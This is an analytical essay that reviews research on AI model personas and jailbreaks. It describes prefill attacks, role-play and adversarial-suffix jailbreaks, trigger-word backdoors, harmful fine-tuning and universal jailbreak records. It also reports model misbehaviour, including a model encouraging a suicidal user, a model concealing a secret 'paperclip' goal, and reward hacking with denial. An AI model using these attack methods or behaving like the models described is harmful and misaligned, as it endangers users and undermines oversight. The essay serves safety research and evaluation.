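Lu and colleagues tested three models in conversations of up to 15 turns, with other language models playing the user. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the assistant persona when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. The pattern was the same with each of the three models that played the user.

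The model's position on the axis depended mostly on what the user had just said, which only partly fits the slow loosening that "drift" suggests. The content of the user's latest message predicted 53–77% of the variation in where the next answer would fall, but hardly any of the change since the previous answer. Long conversations moved the model away from the assistant persona largely because users kept sending messages that had this effect, such as emotional confessions and demands that the model describe its inner experience. Requests for a checklist or an edit brought it back.

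In one conversation, a simulated user confided in Llama, grew attached to it and spoke of leaving the world behind, and Llama endorsed the idea. In another, Qwen called a user whose relatives were worried "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". Capping prevented the harmful replies in both. Neither user was trying to defeat a safeguard, so these cases are better evidence of how loosely training had tied the models to the assistant persona than a deliberate attack would be.

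Distance from the assistant made bad behaviour more likely but did not determine it. In another experiment, the researchers gave Qwen one of 275 roles, let it answer an unrelated question, then asked a harmful one. The further the first answer was from the assistant, the more often the second answer was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant, but the demons gave harmful answers more often.

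None of the three was a frontier model, and none reasoned before answering (Qwen can, but the researchers switched this off). The finding that coding keeps a model stable also may not hold for longer work. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for long sessions in which a model writes and runs code, found persona drift in those sessions too. One of its tests checks whether the model still obeys an instruction to output only a single command. A model that fails this test has become chattier or less obedient, which is very different from encouraging suicide, so the two studies may be measuring different kinds of change under the same name.

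### An "evil" direction

The axis doesn't distinguish an angel from a demon, so researchers need other measurements to identify what sort of character has replaced the assistant. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) explains how to make them. An automated process takes a trait and its description, and writes prompts that encourage or discourage the trait. It then subtracts the model's average activity in the discouraged answers from that in the encouraged ones, which gives a vector for the trait. The researchers did this for evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up, in two small open models. When they added the evil vector to a model's activity, the model began to talk about unethical acts.

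Across system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, the vector became active before the model began its answer, and its activation predicted what the answer would be like. The shift in character therefore came before the bad text and can't merely have reflected it.

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, applied this tool to jailbreaks. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on everyday questions about health, careers or car maintenance, answered by an assistant that was evil, flattering or prone to making things up. Then they embedded malicious requests in wording that suited the trained character. Against the evil versions, these prompts worked 76% of the time in Llama and 81% in Qwen. In the evil Qwen, successful jailbreaks strongly activated the evil direction, while direct malicious requests, which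 the model refused, left that activation near its usual level.

Su and colleagues had trained the evil character into these models. The same prompts worked 1% of the time on the original Llama model and never on the original Qwen model. The experiment shows that a prompt can call up a character that training has made strong, but it gives no reason to think that ordinary models contain an equally strong one.

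The comparison also has a timing problem. Su and colleagues averaged the activity over the whole answer, and compared answers full of malicious instructions with refusals. The malicious answers would probably score higher on an evil direction however the jailbreak had worked. It would be more convincing to measure the activity before the first word of the answer, as Anthropic's experiment did, or to compare the jailbreaks with direct requests that succeeded. Su and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational.

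In another experiment, they trained models on 500 examples in which a trigger word preceded an evil answer and 500 ordinary examples without it. The resulting models refused at least 95% of malicious requests when the trigger was absent, but with the trigger and a suitable prompt, attacks succeeded 89% of the time on Llama and 95% on Qwen. This should worry anyone who tests models by talking to the assistant, because a tester who didn't know the trigger would have seen only good behavior.

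### How much the role contributes

Role-play prompts usually give the model a character, set a scene, and tell it what to produce and how. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) tested every combination of these three parts on four open models. Adding the character to a prompt that already had the other two parts raised harmful compliance by 12.4 percentage points on average. Without a character, adding the scene to the instructions, or the instructions to the scene, raised it by at least three times as much.

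Many attacks called role-play may therefore succeed mostly because of how they frame the task. The prompts in this study had professional settings, though, and their characters were probably quite close to the assistant already, so a villain might contribute more to an attack's success.

Chowdhury and colleagues also measured how differently the models internally represented each harmful request and a harmless one on the same topic. When role-play overcame a refusal, 75–80% of the usual difference remained at the request itself in the later layers of three of the models, but only 9–14% remained where the answer begins. When the model refused despite the role-play, 26–30% remained at that point. This agrees with Chua and colleagues' findings on role-play.

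This trace would appear whether a displaced character knew the request was harmful and didn't care, or the assistant had accepted the task as legitimate. When the researchers edited the models' activity at the start of the answer to undo the effect of the scene, refusals came back, but refusals of harmless requests also rose, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. The edit apparently restored a general readiness to refuse, but little of the assistant's judgement about when to refuse.

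Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, kept each attack fixed and changed only the system prompt, which gave the model one of five ordinary personalities based on the Big Five traits from psychology. None of the personalities related to safety. Telling Llama-2-7B to be conscientious raised one attack's success rate from 2% to 58%. The same personality raised a second attack's success rate by four percentage points and did not raise a third's. In Llama-3.1-8B, a change of personality reduced one attack's success rate from 54% to as little as 2%.

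If jailbreaks succeeded by moving a model to a worse character, the conscientious persona should have been among the safest, but it wasn't. Changing the character also wasn't enough by itself, because harmful requests made without an attack failed under every personality. But the effect of personality wasn't random. When Park and colleagues rewrote each personality description ten times for one model and one attack, the choice of trait accounted for about 74% of the variation in success. The character did matter, but its effect depended on the model and the attack, and not in any simple way on whether the character was good.

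The models Park and colleagues used date from 2023 and 2024, and the jump to 58% occurred in one of the oldest. Newer open models are also vulnerable to role-play. Chowdhury and colleagues tested four models, including Qwen3-14B from 2025, and each refused at most about a tenth of harmful requests on average when given their prompts.

### Character or willingness to help?

In the two small models Zhong and Li studied, the Assistant Axis was almost unrelated both to the refusal direction, with cosine similarities of −0.12 and −0.06, and to the compliant persona discussed earlier, with 0.10 and 0.13. The axis therefore seems to measure more than how ready a model is to refuse, and a model can become much more or less compliant without moving far along it. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that models pushed towards the assistant gave harmless help more often than they refused.

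Zhong and Li's results also suggest that not every lost refusal should be counted as a change of character, because the model may just be malfunctioning. When they pushed Llama towards the compliant persona, only 42% of the answers got past the model's safeguards, while another 56% were incoherent or otherwise broken.

So the axis doesn't measure willingness, but it doesn't measure only good character either. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found that when fine-tuning made models broadly malicious, the internal feature that weakened most was one for explanatory content, which the researchers regard as part of the helpful assistant persona. If explaining things is a large part of how a network represents "assistant", that would explain why, in the insider-trading conversation, a run of explanations returned Qwen to the assistant range but restored only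 some of its refusals.

*Social Priors* (2026) fine-tuned models to change their trust and cooperation. All four versions moved away from the assistant on Lu and colleagues' axis, the antisocial one furthest, but capping along the axis had no effect on the attitudes that the training had instilled. Movement along the axis can therefore accompany a change in disposition without causing it. Capping may work poorly against a character produced by fine-tuning, even if it works well against one induced by a prompt.

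The axis seems to measure several traits that usually occur together after post-training, such as a professional tone, a habit of explaining and decent behaviour. A prompt can sometimes separate these traits.

### Another character or a hidden agent?

When an attack displaces the assistant, the replies could come from the network's own agency, as the shoggoth view allows, or just from another character.

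In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined what remains of the assistant when a small model, Gemma-3-4B, speaks as someone else. They compared the internal features active in the model's ordinary answers, in role-play (as a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and in its stories about characters. The role-play characters kept a core of features associated with the assistant and added their own style and subject matter in later layers. The story characters lacked that core, and none of the features that bring out assistant-like behaviour remained active in the middle and later layers the researchers examined.

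The researchers could also bring the assistant back in the middle of a role-play, after the character had replied, by strengthening certain features. The assistant would then start commenting on how it might play the part. This suggests that role-play often produces the assistant playing a character, whereas a request for fiction may produce characters with much less of the assistant in them. The study used harmless characters and didn't test jailbreaks, so it doesn't show whether the assistant is still present when the model plays a villain, or whether it keeps any scruples if so.

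In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) gave models a second character, an "honest persona" trained into a small set of additional weights. The researchers keep these weights switched off while the main model answers, then switch them on so that the honest persona can review what the main model has just done. They tested this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and deny it. The honest persona judged 96% of answers correctly, while the model without it never admitted to the exploits.

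They also tried to jailbreak this arrangement in Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. An attack counted as successful if the main model produced harmful content and the honest persona approved it. In 30 attempts aimed only at the main model, the honest persona never approved harmful content. When an automated attacker targeted the honest persona, it succeeded after about four attempts on average. A small change to the text that activates the honest persona protected it for 50 attempts in Qwen but made no difference in Gemma.

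A jailbreak can work on one character in a network without working on everything else the network can produce. Thirty failed attacks are still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%. The reviewer also had an easier job, since it read a finished answer with the harm in plain view, while the main model had to recognise the harm beforehand. The reviewer was no more resistant in principle, because a direct attack on it quickly succeeded.

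None of these experiments revealed anything resembling a hidden agent. If there were one behind the assistant, we might expect the same aims to appear however the assistant was displaced. Instead, the aims varied with the prompt. The broker sold information, the companion promised lifelong devotion and the eco-extremist wanted to wreck machinery. Even the mystical voice produced by extreme steering resembles a familiar literary style, and Anthropic suggests that it may be what role-playing characters have in common on average.

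However, these methods would have trouble finding such an agent. Lu and colleagues built their map from characters they could name and ask for, so it leaves out anything that isn't a character. An agent with its own goals might also have no reason to reveal itself when a user asks the model to play a pirate. A better search would move a model out of its assistant character in hundreds of unrelated ways and look for a preference that the base model lacks and that recurs in characters who have no reason to share it. The coin-toss experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 found roughly this kind of preference in text written for the user, but the assistant itself would have had the same preference.

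## Attacks that work below the level of character

An attacker can write the first words of the model's answer, add a string of gibberish to a request, drop the chat format or retrain the network. These attacks don't give the assistant a false belief, as deception does, or give the network another part to play, as role-play does. Because nobody has talked the assistant into anything, the output can look like a glimpse of what lies beneath the assistant.

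### Writing the model's first words

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it, including the model's own earlier words. Whoever runs the model can therefore write the start of the answer and let the model continue. Anthropic used to offer this as a feature, and its *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it for getting answers in a fixed format and for keeping Claude in character during role-play. The Claude 4.6 models now return an error when someone tries it. Developers of open models can't withdraw the option, because anyone who downloads the weights controls what text the model continues from.

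If an attacker writes the start of a model's reply so that it agrees to a harmful request, most open models continue it. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tried 23 kinds of opening on 50 models from six developers. Their main test had 179 plainly harmful requests, mostly about weapons of mass destruction. Among the large recent models, the best single kind of opening worked on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on over 90% for Kimi-K2-Thinking, which had been one of the hardest to break without an opening. When all 23 kinds were used, the success rate approached 100% for nearly all of these models and was 75% for the most resistant, Qwen3-Next Thinking. This allowed 115 attempts per request, the same number the researchers made without an opening. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller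 ones from the same family.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) examines what a supplied opening changes inside the network. The opening can't change how the model reads the request, because the model processes the request first. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a supplied opening cut refusals from 100% to 3%. The harm signal was as strong for requests the model now answered as for those it refused.

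Kwon then stopped the early words of the answer from drawing on the supplied opening. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, compared with 1% in a control that instead blocked access to an equally influential part of the prompt. More tellingly, in the base model, which has had no safety training, the same cut reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control made no difference. A 7-billion-parameter base model behaved much the same way.

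A base model has no assistant to override. If the opening influences it to a similar degree, most of the effect is ordinary text continuation and doesn't require a hidden agent to explain it. Safety training did add a tendency to refuse. When Kwon weakened the opening's influence, the assistant model moved about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal words as the base model did. These are small models, though, and a refusal rate of 24% leaves much of the attack's effect unexplained.

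### Safety training a few words deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, offered an explanation for why the opening matters so much. They compared safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models, using 330 harmful requests and a ready-made harmful answer to each. At every position k in the answer, they measured how differently the two models predicted the next token:

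D_k = Σ_v π_aligned(v | x, y_<k) · log [ π_aligned(v | x, y_<k) / π_base(v | x, y_<k) ]

Here x is the request, y_<k is the part of the harmful answer before position k, and the sum runs over every possible next token v. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when the two models make identical predictions. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, meaning that once a harmful answer had begun, the safety-trained model predicted the rest much as the base model did.

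A little arithmetic shows how a model like this can look safe. If h₁ is the first token of a harmful answer and h_rest is everything after it, then

P(harmful answer | x) = P(h₁ | x) · P(h_rest | x, h₁)

Training can bring the product close to zero by reducing only the first factor. But an attacker who writes h₁ removes that factor, and the second may still be as large as it was before training.

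Qi and colleagues also showed that a few words can make a base model look safe. The base Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its answers with the first few words of a refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words. When they started the safety-trained Llama's answers with five tokens of a harmful answer, its rate rose from near zero to 42.1%, and with 40 tokens it rose to 57%.

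Training on whole refusals changes little beyond the first few words because, according to Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, the base model can already continue a refusal once it has begun. In an idealised case where the model gives the correct next token a probability above 1 − ε, they proved that the gradient of its prediction, which determines how much training can change it, is smaller than C√(2ε) for some constant C. The gradient therefore approaches zero as the model becomes more certain. Real models give the next token a probability nearer 0.5, so the theorem describes a tendency rather than a strict limit.

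The training data contribute too. People who write example refusals don't begin with bomb-making instructions and then refuse. A model that has learned to open with an apology also rarely produces a harmful opening during training, so training rarely penalises what it would write after one.

Qi and colleagues addressed this by creating the missing examples. They trained Llama to refuse 256 harmful requests, with half the refusals coming after as many as 100 tokens of a harmful answer. Attacks that supplied the start of an answer then succeeded in only 2.8–4.5% of cases, and the model remained almost as useful on ordinary tasks. On the same set of requests, attacks with optimised gibberish still succeeded 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%.

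Those models were from 2023 and 2024, but *ShallowDefend*, from October 2026, still describes the safety training of current language models as shallow. But *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) found tokens that the base model favoured throughout the answer, including at the start. Most were punctuation and formatting, so even the opening words kept some of the base model's habits. Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful passage could redirect an answer even after a long refusal. Extending the refusal therefore isn't enough, and a model also has to be able to recover from a harmful passage wherever it occurs.

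Newer training methods have made some progress on this weakness. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a staged method that suppressed unsafe tokens more strongly throughout the answer. Between positions 20 and 100, its measure of suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0, and the models better resisted attacks that supply the opening of the answer. *ShallowDefend* has the model assess a request before committing to a decision, which spreads the effect of training over the assessment. Overwriting the decision still made the answer safer or less safe, so part of the weakness may have moved to that decision.

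A model partway through a harmful answer already seems to have the information it needs to stop. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. The network's activity at that marker separated harmful answers from harmless ones far more clearly than its activity at the last word of the answer, and the separation improved as the answer went on.

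Qi and colleagues measured only harmful answers, so "a few words deep" doesn't describe the assistant persona as a whole. They didn't measure how long the assistant stays honest or courteous in an ordinary conversation. The results do show a limit on the persona's reach. A decent person who noticed that they were reading out instructions for a weapon would stop, even if someone else had written the first line, but many of these models continue.

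According to the persona selection model, the supplied opening works as evidence about the Assistant's character, like the long run of invented exchanges in the previous section. An Assistant whose answer begins by agreeing is probably one who agrees, so the network continues as that Assistant. Kwon's base-model result is compatible with this explanation, since a network keeps any character consistent by keeping the text consistent.

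### Gibberish and the drunken author

Optimised strings are harder for the theory to explain. Zou and colleagues introduced the best-known method in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). A program searches for a string of characters that makes an open model more likely to begin its answer with agreement. The string usually looks like nonsense, but when it was added to requests that models would otherwise have refused, they answered. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found this method ineffective on both models it examined and used strings from a newer source instead.

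If the network generates what the Assistant would do, adding gibberish to a harmful request should make no difference, since a helpful professional wouldn't become more willing to assist a criminal who types nonsense. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic agree that the success of such attacks seems to conflict with their theory. They reply that the gibberish exploits a bug in the network and corrupts its portrayal of the Assistant, so the network still portrays the same character, but badly.

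On the persona selection model, an ordinary mistake, such as miscounting the letters in a word, is like a character in a story giving the wrong boiling point for water. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the right answer. Or the number may have nothing to do with the character and be part of a coded message to the reader. Only the coded message would count against the model, because only then has the author stopped trying to portray someone.

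This could make the theory impossible to refute, because no behaviour can count against it if human-like behaviour confirms it and strange behaviour is always explained as bad writing. Marks and colleagues use the same defence for an arithmetic error. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its reasoning that the sum was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then reversed itself. The model plainly knew the sum, so ignorance can't explain the error. They suggest that the network held conflicting beliefs about the Assistant, namely that it knows arithmetic and that it tends to answer "no" to such questions. That may be right, but an explanation this flexible needs independent support.

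If an attack interferes with a model's mechanisms, researchers should be able to detect the interference inside the network without relying on the model's output. There is some evidence of this for optimised strings. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) found that effective strings dominate the network's activity just before the answer, in an irregular and often extreme way. The strings that worked on the most requests tended to do this most strongly. The study of refusal with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into smaller features, found that tokens in the strings suppressed features involved in refusal. Both findings look more like interference with a mechanism than persuasion.

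A successful attack can produce a clear and organised answer, which would presumably be impossible if the adversarial string impaired the model's writing throughout. The string may affect only the first few words, by disabling the refusal mechanism, after which the model continues normally from a bad start. This would explain why a search for a string that merely makes the model begin by agreeing can yield a full harmful answer.

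Another possibility is that the string has a meaning to the network that people can't see, perhaps that this Assistant does whatever users want. The Assistant's character should then shift more generally. Researchers can measure whether activations shift along persona vectors before the answer begins, and whether the same string makes the model careless or callous about unrelated matters. If the string only disrupts the opening of the answer, those other traits should not change.

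The theory also rules out some results. If many unrelated strings, each optimised only to make a model agree, all led it to pursue the same unrequested aim, bad writing wouldn't explain the consistency, and an agent outside the personas would become a serious explanation. The theory is therefore falsifiable, but a string that merely gets a model to give a forbidden recipe is a poor test of it. Much of the theory's present support also comes from results that researchers knew before Marks and colleagues wrote it down, such as emergent misalignment. Successful predictions of new results would be stronger evidence.

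### When the assistant is not speaking

A more direct way to look beneath the assistant persona is to remove the cues that prompt it. Outside the chat format, Claude models mostly continue text as a base model would, as with the poem request that became part of a data file. Something similar can happen inside a chat. When Claude Opus 4.5 was sent a message containing only an unfilled template field, it continued the message as a Python program. In 2023, researchers found that a long, monotonous repetition task could make an assistant lapse into text resembling its pretraining data.

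Marks and colleagues accept that the assistant persona is gone in these cases. The model instead produces code or web text with no sign of a speaker who wants anything, which counts against the stronger versions of the shoggoth view. The evidence is limited, because an agent might have nothing to gain from a stray piece of code. Still, anyone who cites such a breakdown as evidence of the shoggoth has to explain why the output looks so much like a base model's.

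Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a document with instructions for making a biological weapon, with no user or assistant in the text. A pure text predictor would have written the next step, but the model changed the subject every time. Marks and colleagues report that post-trained models in general strongly resist producing certain extremely harmful material, even outside a conversation.

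This result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that safety training affects only the first few words of a response. The document had already begun to give instructions, so it served as a kind of supplied opening, but Sonnet 4.5 still didn't continue them. The small and open models in the earlier experiments usually did. On this subject, Sonnet 4.5's caution didn't depend on how its answer began, but Anthropic may have trained it especially hard on the subject, so the result may not extend to milder harms.

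The coin-toss experiment from the first section is the other exception. In one version, Sonnet 4.5's preferred task was a probability problem about dice, and the other was to help poison a city's water supply. When continuing the user's message, the model favoured the result that led to the dice problem by 88% to 1%. Its base model typically stayed near even. Marks and colleagues built 50 versions by pairing five liked tasks with five disliked ones and swapping heads and tails.

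So post-training taught the network more than how the Assistant talks. The network may have taken on the Assistant's preferences, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to other characters. Marks and colleagues also suggest that the network may have learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would like.

Zhao and colleagues found that habits trained into a small model's default persona spread to other personas, which gives the leakage explanation some support. But part of the effect may arise because training has made the network avoid text that leads towards mass poisoning. It might then avoid the coin result that leads there without preferring one task to another. A toss between two harmless tasks, one the model likes and one it finds tedious, would help separate a preference from an aversion to dangerous text.

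Under any of these explanations, the preferences that appear are the assistant's own. Both exceptions are evidence against the idea that the network is a neutral simulator with a polite character on top, and they suggest that the assistant's traits also affect text outside its own turns. They don't rule out an agent in the network, but they give no sign of one whose aims conflict with the assistant's, the kind that makes the shoggoth view alarming.

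### The secret goal of making paperclips

One supplied opening appeared to uncover a hidden goal. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 an innocent question about how it differed from other AI assistants. They also wrote the start of its private reasoning, in which the model warned itself not to reveal a secret goal, and stopped before naming the goal. Opus 4 continued the text by giving the goal as making paperclips. It then reasoned that it could keep this hidden by talking about general differences between assistants, and gave the user an ordinary answer.

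Marks and colleagues read this output as a stock character, rather than taking it at face value as a concealed plan behind a pleasant answer, which would fit the shoggoth view. An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a standard example in writing about AI takeover, and they find it extremely implausible that any part of Claude's training would have rewarded that goal. The opening established that the Assistant was an AI with a secret goal, and the network filled in the goal that such an AI would most likely have in its training texts.

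The reading that the model has a hidden goal is convincing mainly because the supplied opening already assumed one. A novelist could also complete the same half-sentence with a wish for paperclips, and we wouldn't suspect the novelist of having that wish. If the model's goal were real, it should reappear when the opening doesn't mention secrets, and it should affect what the model does when it has a chance to act. Auditors who use supplied openings to look for hidden aims therefore risk leading the model to invent one.

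The stock character still deserves some concern. Marks and colleagues mention that AI assistants early in post-training sometimes express a wish to take over the world to make paperclips, with no indication that anyone wrote the wish into an opening. A network playing a science-fiction villain could do real damage if it had access to tools. But the danger would come from a familiar persona, which developers could look for and train against without assuming an alien mind underneath.

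### Retraining the network

An attacker with a model's weights, or access to a service for customising it, can also train the model further. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama-2-7B on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The rate at which it gave harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

The largest changes were again at the start of the answer. To check whether they mattered, the researchers tried a kind of fine-tuning that resists change there. It multiplies the training signal for each token by

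w_t = 2σ(β_t · [log π_aligned(y_t) − log π_θ(y_t)])

where π_θ is the model in training, both probabilities take the preceding text into account, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the new model comes to favour the training token more than the original did. A larger β_t makes it shrink sooner. With β_t high for the first five tokens and low afterwards, the same 100 examples produced harmful answers only 4.6% of the time, against 88.9% with ordinary fine-tuning.

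Another attack seems to target character directly. It trains the model to think of itself as an absolutely obedient agent and to begin every answer by agreeing. This raised the rate of harmful answers from zero to 79.5%, but to only 8.1% when the first five tokens were protected. Most of the damage apparently came from the habit of agreeing rather than from the new identity. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) uses a related defense. It identifies 50 tokens on which a safety-trained Qwen model differs most from its base model, and constrains such tokens during fine-tuning.

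Fine-tuning can make a model give more harmful answers even without an attacker. Training Llama to summarise ordinary conversations raised its rate of harmful answers to 23.4%, though Gemma's rate barely changed.

A successful jailbreak shows something the tested model will do when given a certain input, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights, so a successful fine-tuning attack shows what a different model will do. The developer's safety tests could still have been entirely accurate about the original. The attack measures how easily someone can turn the original into something else, which matters a great deal for open models and customisation services. It provides little evidence about what users could get a model to do if they cannot change its weights.

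Six updates may have been enough because the attack had very little to undo, as the experiment with the first five tokens suggests. A more complicated explanation is that the compliant character who took over had considerable probability all along. That would follow if fine-tuning works like new evidence about who is speaking, but Marks and colleagues consider the strict version of that idea somewhat too strong.

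Six updates on 100 examples are far too few to teach a network chemistry or hacking, so the knowledge in the harmful answers must have been there already, though the willingness to share it may be new. Likewise, training on insecure code could have produced the malice in the models that turned malicious afterward, so their behavior doesn't show that the original model had hidden malice.

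## Why every model breaks, and what jailbreak scores count

Skilled testers have nearly always found an attack that works, whatever kind of attack they use. This is weak evidence that the assistant persona is thin, because there are mathematical reasons to expect models with deep personas to break too. People sometimes cite it as evidence anyway. The amount of work it takes to break a model could be more informative, but most published figures combine the persona's resistance with that of the filters around it.

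### The record so far

The broadest evidence is in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The institute's experts pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests. They had found one for every system whose safeguards they had tested. The answers they got were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, so the attacks only slightly reduced the model's ability.

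Some models had become much harder to jailbreak. The institute compared two leading models released six months apart, using biological misuse requests. An expert broke one in ten minutes with a publicly known technique. The other took more than seven hours and a new attack, roughly 40 times the effort. But these were only two models, tested in one of the most heavily defended domains, and some other recent models could still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks.

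In 2026 the institute tested two OpenAI models. It developed a universal jailbreak for one of them, GPT-5.5, in six hours. The Decoder reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, did no better. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. Some kept working through long tasks in which the model looked for vulnerabilities and developed exploits. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix those jailbreaks, but the institute expects further testing to turn up similar ones.

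The institute's testers had far more access than a customer would. They could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and they saw the classifiers' verdicts as they worked. Kahn notes that this probably sped them up. Live verdicts are very useful for getting past a classifier but much less useful for drawing the assistant out of character, so the hours probably measure mostly how long the testers took to get past the filters.

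"Every model breaks" slightly overstates this evidence. In its short trial of Claude Fable 5, the institute made only partial progress toward a universal jailbreak. But OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model, and the institute might well have found one for Fable 5 in a longer trial.

### Two models that held

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared flagship models from four developers for FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit. They collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, including fictional framings, false authority, invented examples of compliance and encodings. They combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester put together 500 more. They ran the attacks on requests for help with five kinds of harm (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber).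 An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one of these domains.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

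The costs assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's software and tries combinations at random. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at $24 in hacking, Grok 4.5's weakest domain. The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound, because the researchers found no universal jailbreak whose cost they could calculate. Zero successes in 1,000 random combinations are still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%.

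FAR.AI and the institute got opposite results on GPT-5.6 Sol in the same summer because they attacked it differently. FAR.AI prepared its attacks in advance and didn't adapt them to the model's responses, while the institute's testers could adjust theirs after every verdict. OpenAI had also already worked on fixing the jailbreaks those testers reported by the time FAR.AI ran its test. FAR.AI left out automated methods that query a model repeatedly to find what works on it, such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which the UK AI Security Institute introduced in February 2026 to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass their test and still be insecure.

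Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives more recent figures for the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In early December 2026, the chance for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. In a public challenge in November, the rates for 24 models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

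Low rates like these are compatible with universal breakability because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one break in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

At a success rate of 11.4% per attempt, an attacker has an even chance of breaking the model within about six tries. At 0.3%, it takes about 230, which a determined person or a program could still manage.

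Real attempts aren't independent, though. Participants in the November challenge sent 5.7 million messages, an average of more than 1,200 each, and 2.8% of the messages produced a break. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded at least once, whereas almost all would have if they had been equally persistent and skilled. Some probably gave up early, but much of the difference may be due to skill. A break on one request achieves much less than a universal jailbreak, so Gray Swan's percentages and FAR.AI's counts aren't directly comparable.

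### Why even a deep persona should break

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, some prompt will bring out any bad behaviour that a model still has some probability of showing. Their argument uses the same kind of updating as the persona selection model. Suppose a network's output is a mixture of a bad character, P₋, and a good one, P₊:

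P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

Here α is the bad character's weight before anyone has written a prompt. An attacker then adds sentences that the bad character would be more likely to write than the good one. Suppose each sentence favours the bad character by β nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), which means that it multiplies the odds by e^β. After n sentences, the odds of the bad character against the good one are

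[α / (1 − α)] · e^(βn)

The odds are even when this equals 1, which happens at

n = (1/β) · ln[(1 − α)/α]

With β = 0.5, each sentence is about 1.6 times as likely to come from the bad character as from the good one. If the bad character starts with a weight of 0.001, the odds are even after about 14 sentences. If it starts at 0.000001, they are even after about 28. So training that made the character a thousand times rarer would only double the length of the attack. Ten more sentences past even odds would make the bad character about 150 times as likely as the good one.

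The theorem itself asks for more than even odds. To bring the model's average behaviour to within a small distance ε of the bad character's, it guarantees a prompt of length

(1/β) · [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

Wolf and colleagues also worked out how much some common defences help. If the developer begins every conversation with well-behaved text, the attacker needs extra text roughly in proportion to the length of that opening. The assistant's own decent replies also count as evidence for the good character, so the attacker has to outweigh them too. Generating several answers and keeping the best helps very little, because the extra text the attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers.

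They tried this on Llama 2 13B, a chat model from 2023. To stand in for the bad character, they fine-tuned a copy of the model to be disagreeable, then prompted the original with sentences from the copy. The original turned disagreeable after about three sentences. Across the behaviours they studied in the Llama family, they estimated β at 5 to 20 nats per sentence and α at between one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. A model can therefore adopt an extremely rare character within a few sentences if the prompt identifies that character clearly enough.

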